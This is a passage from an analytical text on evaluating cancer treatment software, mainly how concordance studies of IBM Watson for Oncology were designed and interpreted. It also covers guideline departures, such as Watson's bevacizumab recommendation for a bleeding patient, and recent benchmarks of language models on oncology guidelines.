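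One of the few Watson studies to report a kappa comes from Gil Medical Center in South Korea. Kim, Woo and colleagues (2019), in *Early experience with Watson for oncology in Korean patients with colorectal cancer*, found a concordance of 46.4% under the strict rule and 87.0% under the loose one, in 69 patients. They calculated kappa for a simpler comparison, whether the board and Watson each stayed within the NCCN guidelines. The board did so for 67 patients and Watson for 64. With totals that high, the two would both stay within the guidelines, or both depart from them, about 90% of the time by chance alone:

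(67/69 × 64/69) + (2/69 × 5/69) ≈ 0.90

Kim and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.255, which corresponds to an observed agreement of about 93%. This is only slightly higher than the 90% expected by chance.

Kappa is also an imperfect measure, because it becomes unstable when nearly every case falls into one category. The counts imply that the board and Watson both departed from the guidelines for just one patient. If they had both done so for two, with the same totals, kappa would have been about 0.55. The low value therefore does not show that Watson performed badly on these patients. The board and Watson both recommended guideline treatment for nearly all 69 patients, so the sample reveals very little about whether Watson can identify the exceptions.

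The agreement rate also depends on how many treatments the software lists. Coiera observed that a match with a single recommended treatment is a one-to-one comparison, while a match with the "for consideration" list compares one treatment with an unknown number. If five treatments are plausible and the software marks three of them green or yellow, a doctor who picked one of the five at random would match 60% of the time. Coiera suggested reporting how far down the list the board's choice appeared, as researchers commonly do when evaluating search engines.

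The Hospitalist's report on the 2016 conference gives a concordance of 67.9% for triple-negative breast cancer, which lacks the three receptors doctors usually target with drugs, and 35% for metastatic cancers without one of those receptors, HER2. Somashekhar himself thought the number of available treatments affected the results, since doctors have fewer options for triple-negative disease. If he is right, part of the difference reflects how many drugs exist for each cancer, and a high score may mean only that the decision was easy.

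The rule for counting matches also affects concordance in other systems. Lung Cancer Assistant, the British prototype, had two versions, one based on guideline rules and one on estimated probabilities. According to Oehring and colleagues, when partial matches counted, concordance with the treatments patients had received was 79% for the guideline version and 76% for the probability version. When only exact matches counted, it was 57% and 27%, a much larger difference between the two versions.

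### The people who enter the data

Two senior oncology fellows read each Manipal patient's file, found the facts Watson required and decided how to enter them. Coiera argued that this may have been the harder part, leaving the software with an easier classification task. He also noted that nobody had tested whether the two fellows would have entered the same patient's data in the same way. A kappa score for agreement between their entries would have shown how far the result depended on who entered the data. At another hospital, where less experienced staff entered the data, the same software might agree with the local doctors less often.

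A single data entry can determine Watson's recommendation. A Chinese study of colon cancer included a patient whose blood test indicated very poor kidney function, and Watson did not recommend a common drug combination, capecitabine with oxaliplatin. The doctors suspected a temporary abnormality, repeated the test a week later, and gave the combination after the result improved. The study counted this as a disagreement between Watson and the doctors, although Watson's recommendation was reasonable given the first test result.

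Measuring concordance also assumes that the doctors and the software decide independently. Choi, Chung and colleagues (2019), in *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology*, studied 65 patients with advanced stomach cancer at Gil Medical Center. The doctors' choice matched one of Watson's green treatments in 41.5% of cases and a green or yellow one in 87.7%. They write in one passage that the board had already reviewed all the cases, and in another that it made its final decision with reference to Watson's choice. If the second description is right, some of the agreement may have come from doctors following the software.

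### Pooling the studies

*A meta-analysis of Watson for Oncology in clinical application* (Zhou, Zeng and Li, 2021) combined nine studies from China, India and South Korea. Concordance was 81.5% under the loose rule, which counts yellow treatments as agreement, and 52.7% under the strict rule. The paper's summary gives the 81.5% directly after a total of 2,463 patients, but that total applies to the strict figure. The loose figure covers 1,807 patients, because a South Korean study of 656 colon cancer patients did not report yellow treatments separately.

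The 81.5% also appears to contain an arithmetical error. Zhou and colleagues give 1,473 matches, but their counts for early and advanced cancer, 1,026 and 496, add up to 1,522, or 84.2%. The rest of their data also add up to 1,522, with 1,462 matches in seven studies that reported every category and 60 in Kim and colleagues' study.

A more serious problem has the opposite effect on the figure. The meta-analysis must have used the 93% from Manipal's second review, because it counts 792 matches among 890 breast cancers. With only the 466 original matches from Manipal, the two other breast cancer studies would have needed 326 matches from 252 patients, which is impossible. Manipal's 638 patients make up over a third of the 1,807, so using the original result instead lowers the corrected total from 84% to about 77%.

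| Study | Cases | Green only | Green or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somashekhar and colleagues, breast, original decisions | 638 | 46% | 73% |
| Kim and colleagues, colorectal | 69 | 46.4% | 87.0% |
| Choi and colleagues, stomach | 65 | 41.5% | 87.7% |
| Zhou and colleagues, seven studies with full data | 1,738 | 55.2% | 84.1% |

In the remaining cases from the seven studies, the doctors chose either a treatment that Watson had marked red (166 patients, or 9.6% of all patients) or one that was not among Watson's options (110 patients, or 6.3%).

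Studies differed in how they handled patients whom Watson could not process. The Manipal researchers excluded several rare types of breast cancer because Watson had not been trained on them. A Chinese lung cancer study began with 182 patients, excluded 33 whom Watson did not support, and found a concordance of 65.8% among the other 149. Counting the 33 as disagreements would have lowered concordance to about 54%. The 65.8% figure is more useful to a doctor who already has a recommendation from Watson, and the 54% figure is more useful to a hospital deciding whether to buy it.

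Results also varied greatly by cancer and by country. In the meta-analysis, concordance under the loose rule ranged from 89% for breast cancer to 58% for stomach cancer, and a pilot in Copenhagen found full agreement in only about a third of cases. An average of such different results depends more on which hospitals published than on the software.

### What agreement can prove

Even if concordance is measured perfectly, it does not show whether the shared choice was a good one. *Concordance as evidence in the Watson for Oncology decision-support system* (Tupasela and Di Nucci, 2020) illustrates this with four imaginary hospitals. At the first, Watson and the doctors agree on the best treatments, so Watson adds reassurance but no new knowledge. At the second, they agree on treatments that give poor survival, so the doctors become more confident in their mistake and the developers conclude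 that the software works. Watson and the doctors disagree at the other two hospitals, with Watson right at the third and the doctors right at the fourth. Concordance would be equally high at the first two hospitals and equally low at the last two.

The argument is correct, but it can understate the value of agreement. Suppose each patient has one right treatment and a board finds it 85% of the time. If the software matches the board in 73% of cases, it could be right for as few as 58% of patients, if all the board's mistakes fall among the matches, or as many as 88%, if every match is correct and the software succeeds wherever the board fails. At a concordance of 93%, the range narrows to between 78% and 92%. High agreement with a good board therefore rules out a very bad program. But the calculation requires the board's own success rate, which a concordance study doesn't measure.

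Choi and colleagues cite a comparison at Memorial Sloan Kettering in which Watson's recommendations matched physicians' in more than 90% of 103 early breast cancer cases. That hospital's doctors had trained Watson, so the result mainly shows that it had learned what they taught it. Agreement with doctors in Bangalore or Incheon is a more independent test, although doctors everywhere read many of the same trials and can share the same mistakes.

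### A masked comparison in Bangkok

When a doctor and Watson disagree, someone has to judge both treatments to find out which is right. Suwanvecho and colleagues had the Bumrungrad panel do this for patients the hospital had treated between January 2017 and July 2018, before its doctors could have seen Watson's advice on them. The researchers paired each treatment with a green option from Watson. The panel, four of the hospital's cancer specialists, then rated both treatments in the 147 pairs that differed, without knowing the source of either. The masking matters because a doctor's opinion of computers, good or bad, could otherwise affect the ratings.

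| Cancer | Pairs | Watson's option unacceptable | Clinicians' treatment unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast | 126 | 36 | 33 |
| Lung | 88 | 24 | 9 |
| Colon | 70 | 11 | 3 |
| Rectal | 29 | 4 | 2 |
| All | 313 | 75 | 47 |

Overall, the panel rejected Watson's option in 24% of pairs and the clinicians' treatment in 15%. These totals include 28 pairs in which the panel rejected both. Watson did about as well as the clinicians on breast cancer and clearly worse on lung cancer.

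The panel judged Watson's option unacceptable in only about half of the 147 disagreements. In 66 of the disagreements, it rejected exactly one of the two treatments, and in 19 of those it rejected the clinician's. An ordinary concordance study would have counted all 19 against Watson.

Several features of the design affected the totals, in different directions. The panel judged treatments by Bumrungrad's own practice, which favored the hospital's clinicians because they presumably followed local habits more closely than software from New York did. The researchers included only cases in which Watson's option was available in Thailand, which helped Watson by excluding a common reason for its failures abroad. When the panel met in 2019, some treatments from 2017 were out of date, which probably explains some of the 28 cases in which it rejected both options. The panel did not review cases in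 which Watson and the clinician recommended the same treatment, so any mistakes they shared went unrecorded.

IBM paid for the study, and several IBM employees were co-authors. Because the main comparison went against IBM's product, the funding is a weaker reason to doubt this study than those with flattering results. Suwanvecho and colleagues drew a conclusion more favorable to Watson than the results in their table. They emphasized that 70% of Watson's options were identical to the clinicians' treatments or acceptable alternatives, and that the clinicians had also made choices the panel rejected.

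### When doctors change their minds

Agreement studies compare doctors and software working separately, but hospitals use them together. *A prospective blinded study of 1000 cases*, a 2019 conference summary by Somashekhar, Sepúlveda and colleagues, describes a larger study at Manipal that came closer to real use. A tumor board discussed each patient, reached a decision and then looked at Watson's recommendation and supporting articles. The cases, from 2016 to 2018, were 620 breast cancers, 130 lung, 126 colon and 124 rectal. The board changed its decision in 136 of them (13.6%). It gave newer evidence as the reason for 55% of the changes, a better personalized alternative for 30%, and new insights from genetic and other patient data or from clinical experience for 15%.

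The summary calls the 13.6% an "incremental advantage", but it would be one only if the new decisions were better than the old ones, which nobody tested. The board itself gave the reasons for the changes, after it had made them. No independent panel compared the two treatments, and the summary doesn't report how the patients fared. Some of the 136 changes may have been valuable, particularly where the board had missed a recent trial. Others may have replaced a suitable treatment with a less suitable one that the software recommended, because doctors can give too much weight to a confident recommendation backed by articles.

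The study also lacked a comparison group. A board that reviews a case twice will sometimes change its mind even without Watson, because a member remembers something or the discussion goes differently. The researchers could have separated this from Watson's effect by having the board review some cases again without Watson's advice. They could also have used the Bangkok method and shown the old and new decisions, unlabelled, to outside specialists.

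The reported concordance of 92% is also odd, because it implies about 80 disagreements among 1,000 cases, fewer than the 136 cases in which the board changed its decision. Perhaps the researchers measured concordance after these changes, or perhaps the board often moved from a yellow treatment to a green one. If they measured it afterwards, Watson's influence on the board raised the concordance.

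McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, tested doctors outside their own specialty, the group IBM most hoped to help, using 88 breast cancer cases from a New Jersey cancer center. Three breast cancer specialists in the study gave 223 answers in total, choosing a green treatment 78.5% of the time and a green or yellow one 87.9% of the time. One of them, who had previously worked at Memorial Sloan Kettering, chose green somewhat more often than her colleagues (84% against 75%), but the difference could easily be due to chance.

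Ten oncologists who treated other cancers then answered before and after seeing Watson's advice. The screen showed this advice together with data from Cota on how similar patients had been treated and how long they had survived. The oncologists' share of green or yellow choices rose from 75.5% to 95.3%, and they changed about 39% of their decisions. The breast cancer specialists changed only 6.4% of theirs, and their agreement with Watson did not rise.

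McNamara and colleagues concluded that Watson "was able to improve treatment decisions" among the non-specialists. But they measured improvement as agreement with Watson, so any doctor who followed its recommendation improved by definition. For one patient, an 85-year-old woman with stage IIIA cancer, Watson recommended hormone treatment, while all three specialists independently chose a chemotherapy regimen that Watson had marked red. A non-specialist who switched from the specialists' choice to Watson's would have counted as an improvement.

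At least two specialists chose red treatments in only seven of the 88 cases, so following Watson probably brought the non-specialists closer to the specialists most of the time. That counts in the software's favor, and it is more relevant to a clinic without a breast cancer specialist than any of the figures from Manipal. The researchers could have tested it directly by scoring the non-specialists' answers against the specialists' answers. This would still have measured agreement between doctors, but at least it would not have used Watson's own recommendations as the standard.

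### Agreement as an early check

Concordance studies are cheap and quick, and they put no patient at risk when researchers use records of completed care. A program that matched a competent board in 20% of cases would need repair before anyone tried it in a clinic. The pattern of disagreements is often more useful than the total. For example, IBM learned from low scores for stomach cancer in Korea that the software lacked a drug combination that Korean doctors used routinely. Despite his criticism, Coiera accepted such measures as an early technical check that can help show whether a major trial is worth doing.

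Software that reliably matched a board could also save time. The Hospitalist reports that the doctors at Manipal took a mean of 20 minutes to capture and analyze a patient's data, while Watson took a median of 40 seconds. The 40 seconds probably does not include the time the fellows spent reading the files and typing in the facts. A small Chinese study that Zhou and colleagues cite found a more modest gain, with Watson's report taking 7.3 minutes to obtain and a board discussion taking 15.5. Hospitals save none of this time if the board still has to discuss the patient, and a hospital that skipped the discussion would need better evidence than concordance that doing so was safe.

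Norden made the public case for these studies in June 2017 in IBM Watson Health's *A Trusted Treatment Option from Watson*, where he compared the software to a trusted colleague. He wrote that other oncologists' opinions about a patient sometimes changed his plan and sometimes gave him more confidence in it. The comparison fairly describes how a doctor might use Watson, but colleagues are most useful when they notice something the doctor has missed, and a concordance study counts every such occasion as a disagreement. According to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*, IBM expected some disagreement, since software that always agreed with doctors would add little. A Dutch company working with IBM to introduce Watson in the Netherlands told STAT it had no interest in concordance and wanted to know "whether the system will challenge us in our thinking".

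On June 26, Norden gave his colleagues at IBM a much harsher assessment. An internal presentation that STAT obtained described IBM's agreement studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". It added that experienced customers would want strong prospective evidence that the product improved compliance with guidelines, saved money and raised the quality of care, and that the current system was unlikely to do any of these. Norden nevertheless advised against a rigorous study at that time, calling it "a very high-risk endeavor that could be embarrassing at best" and warning of serious harm to the business at worst.

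STAT's quotations do not identify the studies Norden had in mind or show that anyone set out to mislead. Researchers can choose a one-sided design for convenience, because a board can review 172 cases in far less time than 638. But the description fits the second review at Manipal exactly, and Norden knew that study well. He promoted its results in December 2016 and co-wrote the paper, which appeared in early 2018. The paper concluded that Watson might be especially helpful at hospitals with few breast cancer experts. As Coiera pointed out, however, the researchers tested it at a major cancer center, with trained oncologists entering the data, and collected no evidence on how its advice affected doctors' decisions or their patients' health.

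## When a recommendation departs from clinical guidelines

A published guideline seems a fairer standard for software than the habits of one hospital's doctors, because many specialists have agreed on it and anyone can look it up. Norden's slides listed departures from the NCCN guidelines among Watson for Oncology's faults, and doctors in several countries complained that its advice did not fit their patients. The problems ranged from advice that could have killed a patient to advice that named a drug the local insurer would not pay for.

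### Five kinds of departure

The examples in this table are for Mrs. Dunn, the retired piano teacher with lung cancer and weak kidneys.

| Kind of departure | What a reviewer checks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contraindicated treatment | The drug's safety warnings, against the patient's record | A full dose of cisplatin despite her kidney results |
| Outdated advice | The guideline version in force on the day of the advice | A regimen that the guideline dropped last year |
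| One institution's preference | Whether other guidelines or hospitals support the treatment | A drug pairing that only the training hospital favors |
| Local mismatch | Availability, insurance and usual doses where she lives | A drug that her insurer does not cover |
| Justified exception | A reason specific to her, and the evidence for it | A less usual drug that protects the feeling in her fingers |

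Before using the table, a reviewer should check that the recommendation was based on correct facts. *When AI joins the table*, a test of language models on sarcoma cases, describes a model that recommended postoperative radiotherapy on the false assumption that a patient had already had surgery. Comparing such advice with a guideline would miss the error about surgery.

The reviewer checks for contraindications next, because they are the most urgent and seldom depend on the country. If the treatment is safe, the reviewer looks up the guideline that applied on that date. If an earlier version listed the treatment but the current one omits it, the treatment is outdated. If no version ever listed it, the reviewer can consult other countries' guidelines and specialists elsewhere. Support only from the hospital that trained the system suggests an institutional preference. A pharmacist can usually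 settle questions about supply, insurance and dose.

An exception to guidelines is justified only by a reason that concerns the patient and would have persuaded a doctor before anyone knew the result. Software rarely makes such exceptions, because the reasons are often missing from the data it receives. More often, the software gives standard advice and the doctor departs from it. Choi and colleagues describe a Korean patient with recurrent stomach cancer who had responded well to FOLFOX, a chemotherapy combination. Watson recommended two other drugs, and the tumor board chose FOLFOX again.

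### Bevacizumab for a bleeding patient

The clearest case of dangerous advice is in Norden's July 2017 presentation. According to STAT, Watson recommended chemotherapy with bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with newly diagnosed lung cancer and signs of severe bleeding. At the time, the drug's American label carried a boxed warning that it could cause severe or fatal hemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. No difference in national practice could justify the recommendation. Eric Topol, a cardiologist and director of the Scripps Translational Science Institute, called dangerous advice from an algorithm "extremely worrisome".

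If the case came from IBM's system testing and not from a real patient, as Memorial Sloan Kettering believed, the test served its purpose by exposing the fault. But the hospital's explanation does not show whether the version customers were using at the time would have given the same advice.

Norden's presentation cited the case while criticizing the hospital for departing from NCCN guidelines and, in some instances, for an "unconventional interpretation of evidence". Such an interpretation might explain a preference for one chemotherapy regimen over another, but it can hardly explain recommending bevacizumab for a man who is bleeding. More likely, the model gave too little weight to the bleeding, or the training cases included too few patients like him.

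Bevacizumab was a reasonable drug for some lung cancer patients. In the blinded comparison at Bumrungrad hospital in Bangkok, Suwanvecho and colleagues list two patients with stage IV lung cancer for whom Watson recommended cisplatin, pemetrexed and bevacizumab. The panel accepted this combination for one patient, a 70-year-old, and rejected the hospital's choice of palliative radiation because it thought the patient should have chemotherapy. For the other patient, the panel rejected Watson's combination because bevacizumab carried a risk of bleeding and cost more than the hospital's treatment. The published notes don't show whether safety or local cost mattered more.

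The panel's cisplatin cases are also hard to classify. Watson recommended two cisplatin combinations for 75-year-olds with lung cancer. Only the one with etoposide, which the panel rejected as too toxic, comes close to a contraindication. But age is only a rough guide to kidney function and general fitness, so a reviewer would want to see the patient's test results. A hospital with different practices might have accepted the combination for a fit 75-year-old.

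For a patient with stage IIIB rectal cancer, the panel rejected both Watson's regimen and the clinicians' as out of date. Both regimens included fluorouracil and radiation, and Watson's added an initial course of fluorouracil with leucovorin. But the panel met in 2019, after the patient's treatment, and the clinicians' choice may have been current when they made it. To judge Watson fairly, a reviewer would need to know when it produced its recommendation and which version of the guideline was in effect then.

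In another case, both Watson and the doctors should have made an exception but did not. Watson recommended fulvestrant with palbociclib for a woman with stage IV breast cancer and a poor performance status, and her doctors gave her eribulin. The panel rejected both because she could not tolerate that kind of drug treatment.

### Complaints from Denmark, South Korea and Taiwan

Oncologists at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project. Leif Jensen, who directed the center that includes the oncology department, told STAT that the software relied too heavily on American studies and too little on large trials from Europe and elsewhere, according to Scientific American. If he was right, many of the disagreements reflected American or institutional preferences. But the Danish study was unpublished, so outsiders could not tell how many of Watson's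 recommendations were unsafe, outdated or simply different, or how often the Danish doctors had made the worse choice.

The Korean evidence is more detailed. At a breast cancer conference in 2017, researchers reported that South Korea's national insurance did not cover the treatment Watson recommended most often. Choi and colleagues gave reasons for all 38 stomach cancer cases in which the board chose none of Watson's green treatments.

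| Reason for disagreement | Cases |
|---|---|
| After surgery, the board chose the drug S-1 alone; Watson recommended chemotherapy with radiation, or two other drugs | 19 |
| For metastatic cancer, the board and Watson chose different chemotherapy combinations | 11 |
| The patient wanted to join a clinical trial | 3 |
| The patient refused a drug that insurance did not cover | 3 |
| The patient's medical history | 2 |

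Most of the 38 cases reflect a difference in national practice, because Korean doctors routinely use S-1 and American doctors do not. According to the paper's summary, however, Watson recommended drugs "considered outdated in Korea", which shows how easily a reviewer can mistake a national difference for old advice. Nine of the 19 patients who received S-1 after surgery were older or had complicated medical histories, so their doctors may also have been making exceptions for them. The paper describes the 11 metastatic cancers as HER2-positive but elsewhere counts only five such patients among all the disagreements, so that label is probably wrong for some of the 11. The paper does not list a contraindication to Watson's treatment among the reasons.

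Jeng-Fong Chiou of the Taipei Cancer Center expected Watson's advice to be useful because doctors in Taiwan follow the same guidelines as American doctors. But his patients often receive lower doses to limit side effects, so his oncologists would have to adjust the recommendations. A concordance study that compares only drug names would count these cases as agreement, even if the recommended dose was too high for the patient.

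IBM answered these complaints by saying that hospitals could adapt the software. At Bumrungrad, where oncologists follow Japanese guidelines for stomach cancer, the doctors saw little point in that. Nan Chen, who ran the hospital's Watson program, said they did not need software to repeat the treatments they had just taught it. He thought the adapted version was far more valuable at UB Songdo, the Mongolian hospital without cancer specialists. But doctors there were also the least able to notice if a treatment chosen for Bangkok did not suit patients in Mongolia.

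### Is advice that departs from a guideline wrong?

The argument that it is wrong needs four premises:

1. One guideline applies to the patient.
2. That guideline reflects the current evidence.
3. The evidence shows that the treatments it lists are better than those it leaves out.
4. Nothing about this patient changes the comparison.

If all four are true, recommending an unlisted treatment is a mistake. In practice, each of them is often false.

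Many patients fall under several guidelines, and where these disagree, every treatment choice departs from at least one. The tumor board in *Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making for Colorectal Cancer Treatment Strategy*, the Shanghai study of 250 cases, used American, European and Chinese guidelines. Disagreement between guidelines does not excuse every departure, however. Early in the study, Watson still listed irinotecan as an option after surgery for stage II and III cancer, although neither the Chinese nor the American guideline recommended it outside a trial. A later version corrected this.

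Guidelines also fall behind the research. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* attributes this to the growing number of trials, frequent changes in drug approvals and insurance, and treatments that depend on more and more biological markers. NCCN revises its guidelines at least once a year, but other bodies can take much longer. Germany replaced its January 2019 colorectal guideline only in September 2025, according to the references in *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer* (Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues, 2026). A German tumour board could therefore have been right to depart from the guideline in 2024 if a convincing new trial supported a different treatment.

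Most NCCN recommendations rest on lower-level evidence and the panel's agreement, and a treatment may be missing from the guidelines because nobody has compared it with the listed ones. But weak evidence for a listed treatment is not evidence for the software's alternative. If no good trial supports either treatment, a vote of at least 85% on a panel from many cancer centers deserves more weight than the opinion of the one or two doctors who trained Watson for a particular cancer.

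Good doctors depart from guidelines for individual patients. In Krollmann and colleagues' study of 30 patients with digestive cancers, the German hospital's tumor board fully followed the national guideline in only 21. The paper suggests that frailty, other illnesses or incomplete records may explain the other nine. These explanations are plausible, but a hospital could offer them for any departure, so they are more convincing if the board records its reason when it makes the decision.

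Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the clinical utility of large language models for hepatocellular carcinoma*, gave three language models the records of 13,614 Korean liver cancer patients, along with American and European guidelines. The models' recommendations matched the treatment patients had received in 27% to 33% of cases. In early-stage cancer, patients whose treatment matched ChatGPT 4o's recommendation had a death rate about 26% lower than those whose treatment differed from it. In advanced cancer, the death rate was 65% higher among patients whose treatment matched.

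Patients whose treatment matched the models' recommendations differed from those whose treatment did not, so the study does not establish that doctors should follow guidelines in early disease and depart from them in advanced disease. In early disease, the models often recommended surgery, and the patients who did not get it had weaker livers. In advanced disease, doctors often treated the tumor directly instead of giving the drugs or supportive care that the models recommended, mainly in healthier patients. Cancer had spread beyond the liver in 24% of the patients whose treatment differed from ChatGPT's recommendation, compared with 62% of those whose treatment matched it. Yang and colleagues adjusted for such differences and the pattern remained, but the registry lacked details such as the tumor's exact position, which can determine whether surgery is possible. Because the study compared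 the models' advice with doctors' treatments, it also does not show how often the models followed the guidelines.

The Shanghai study has the same problem. Patients for whom Watson and the board disagreed died sooner, and the study cites older age and more complicated disease as probably important reasons.

The four premises still support a weaker conclusion, that a departure from a guideline needs a reason, and that the reason must be better when the guideline's evidence is strong or the possible harm is serious. It is easy to give a reason for treating a Korean patient with S-1, but there is no adequate reason for the departure in the bleeding man's case.

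### Whose preferences the software showed

Andrew Seidman defended Memorial Sloan Kettering's "unapologetic bias" by arguing that long experience is the best guide where trials are lacking. The hospital also responded to the complaint that it neglected foreign research, saying that the literature it supplied to Watson included *The Lancet*, the *BMJ* and the *European Journal of Cancer*. This does not answer Jensen's complaint, because the attached articles had no influence on Watson's rankings.

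Specialists much closer to New York also disagreed with those preferences. McNamara and colleagues report that oncologists at the New Jersey cancer center found Watson's recommendations for older women more aggressive than their own practice, but the paper gives no figures. For one 77-year-old with a small stage IA breast cancer, Watson recommended chemotherapy, while two specialists chose hormone treatment.

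The strongest reply to Seidman is that users could not tell when they were seeing Memorial Sloan Kettering's preference. IBM advertised the hospital as Watson's only trainer, but a doctor also needed to know whether a particular green treatment came from a guideline, a trial or the hospital's habits. Published descriptions of the color differ. McNamara and colleagues, some of whom worked for IBM, write that green represented the hospital's preferred approach, while the Korean and Shanghai papers say it meant strong evidence. A doctor who believed green meant strong evidence would have been much slower to overrule the software.

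Suwanvecho and colleagues mention a setting that added NCCN guidelines to the evidence shown for each treatment. This would have helped a doctor spot an institutional preference, at least for American patients, but not assumptions about money. Pilar Ossorio, a professor of law and bioethics at the University of Wisconsin, pointed out that the training cases ignored the economic and social problems of patients in poorer countries, and warned that software makes such biases harder to recognize.

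### Why updates were slow

When the standard treatment changes within a week, as it did for metastatic lung cancer, a guideline panel can rewrite a page, and the programmers of a rule-based system can change a branch of the decision tree. Watson had learned from cases, so its trainers had to add the new literature, write cases in which the new treatment was correct, and reconsider old cases based on the previous standard. "You have to put in the literature, you have to put in cases," said Mark Kris, the lead trainer. The trainers then had to check that the changes had not made Watson's advice worse for other patients.

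The Shanghai team recorded how long IBM took to act on its requests, and individual corrections could take many months despite the regular updates. In May 2017 the team asked for an assessment of high-risk features in stage II cancer, because Watson was recommending observation alone for patients who should have had further treatment under Chinese guidelines. The assessment arrived eight months later, in January 2018. New criteria for treatment before surgery took four months. IBM had not yet replied to two other requests when the team compiled its list.

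Within the month, IBM granted one request from the team, which was to limit chemotherapy after surgery to patients under 80, as was the practice in Shanghai. But the paper says that doctors should carefully assess the health of patients 80 and older to weigh the benefits and risks. If the change also reached other hospitals, a healthy 82-year-old elsewhere may have lost a useful option because of one hospital's preference.

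### Language models and cancer guidelines

The best-known early test of a chatbot against cancer guidelines is *Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots for Cancer Treatment Information* (Chen, Kann and colleagues, 2023), which compared ChatGPT's advice on breast, prostate and lung cancer with NCCN guidelines. According to the review *Chatbots in Cancer Applications, Advantages and Disadvantages*, about a third of the recommendations departed from the guidelines, and the advice changed with the wording of the question. Researchers still cite the result, for example in *Performance of leading large language models in adhering to clinical guidelines*, but the test is now mainly of historical interest because OpenAI has since replaced that model several times.

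Newer tests judge AI recommendations against different standards. Krollmann and colleagues used German guidelines, and Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, built questions from NCCN guidelines. *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* used a tumor board's decisions on liver cancer. Babic, Umihanic and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma*, asked four oncologists to rate how strongly they agreed that each model's advice matched a tumor board's decision.

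| Test | Models | Cases | Main result | Poor or unsafe advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krollmann and colleagues | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 30 digestive cancers, three runs each | Full agreement with the guideline in 70% of cases | Major departure in 14 of 90 runs (16%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nine, released June 2025 to April 2026 | 1,586 guideline questions | 16% to 37% correct | Acted too early in 4% to 21% |
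| *Performance of GPT-based large language models in hepatocellular carcinoma stratification* | GPT-4 and GPT-5.4, among others | 106 liver cancers | GPT-4: 45% or 52% correct, depending on the prompt; GPT-5.4: 70% or 73% | GPT-4: 36% or 30% incorrect; GPT-5.4: 17% or 13% |
| Babic and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 151 melanomas | Mean rating of 3.0 to 3.3 out of 4 | 6% to 21% of ratings unfavorable |

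The last column does not show how many patients would have been harmed. Among the runs with a "major departure" in the German study, six recommended an unnecessary course of chemotherapy, six left out a necessary one, and the other two gave no definite recommendation.

In about 84% of Zhang and colleagues' guideline questions, the correct response was to ask for more information before acting. For example, a model should request genetic tests before recommending certain drugs for metastatic colorectal cancer. Failing to ask was a real mistake, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's score of 37%, the best on these questions, does not mean that it would have mistreated the other 63% of patients. It is more worrying that GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview committed to an action too early in about 21% of questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recommended a contraindicated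 drug in 6% of a separate set of 419 colorectal cases, the highest rate of the nine models. The standard in those cases was the treatment described in a published case report, and journals tend to publish unusual cases.

All nine models failed 36% of the guideline questions. Zhang and colleagues think fixing this will probably take a different design, not more training data. Their test covers one generation of models, and newer ones may do better.

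A high score can also mislead when most patients receive the same treatment. The board chose surgery alone for 68% of the melanoma patients, often a simple choice. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, models agreed with about 60% to 70% of 107 board decisions on cancers of the liver, pancreas and bile ducts. That board chose chemotherapy in 72% of the cases, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have matched the type of treatment at least as often. *Feasibility and Concordance of a Large Language Model (ChatGPT-5)* cites a pancreatic cancer study in which a model was right 79% of the time but identified none of the patients who should have had chemotherapy before surgery.

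AI models sometimes score higher than doctors. In *Evaluating Large Reasoning Models Versus Human Multidisciplinary Teams in Lung Cancer Decision-Making*, experts rated GPT-5-Thinking's recommendations higher than those of the hospital's tumor board. The paper cautions that models tend to write complete checklists, which can earn high ratings on a structured scale. By contrast, the best of 14 models scored only 2.78 out of 5 in *OpenTumorBoard* (2026), which uses recordings of real tumor board meetings. Scores measured how closely a model matched the board's conclusions, so a sensible alternative recommendation could lose points.

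A model's training ends months or years before doctors use it, so its advice can be outdated. An obvious remedy is to give the model a current guideline, since updating a document is easier than rewriting hundreds of training cases. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* found that Gemini 2.5, a general model with access to guidelines, matched a board's decisions more often than MedGemma, a medical model without them. The two models differed in other ways, so the guidelines may not account for the whole gap.

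A model can have the right guideline and still not follow it. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (2026) tested models in simulated conversations across medical specialties. Every model recognized guideline content more often than it applied it. Changing the guideline can also cause errors. *TumorBoard* (2026) describes a system of several cooperating models for brain cancer, which made harmful recommendations in 7.2% of cases when its developers changed the guideline version. Adding a safety check reduced the release of harmful advice by 7.8 percentage points, but the system then unnecessarily withheld advice in another 4.3% of cases.

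Some errors are unrelated to guidelines. *Challenges in AI Based Tumor Board Case Summarization and Recommendations* found that AI models tended to recommend more tests and more aggressive treatment than the tumor board had. In one case, the board thought lymphoma was unlikely and planned follow-up scans for a patient without symptoms. Google's Gemma model described the same patient as having a lymphoma that had resisted treatment and spread to the brain.

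Language models also give different answers to the same question. Krollmann and colleagues entered each German case three times, in identical words on different days, and compared the answers under German, European and American guidelines. All three answers agreed in only 61 of 90 combinations of case and guideline. The researchers used the majority answer as the model's recommendation, but a doctor who asks only once may get the minority answer, with no way of knowing it.

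## What clinical validation requires

Comparing the software's advice with doctors' decisions or guidelines shows how closely they agree. Validation also has to establish how the software performs on real patients and, eventually, whether those patients do better because of it. Testers usually begin with retrospective studies, which use records of patients whose care has already been decided, because the software's mistakes can't harm them. They then move to prospective validation, a test planned in advance and run on new patients as they arrive.

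The simplest example is a program that predicts which patients will suffer serious kidney damage if they receive cisplatin, a prediction like the one Martin Kohn proposed at IBM. A hospital can compare each prediction with the patient's later blood tests, which serve as the reference standard (the answer treated as correct when a system is scored).

### Sensitivity, specificity and predictive value

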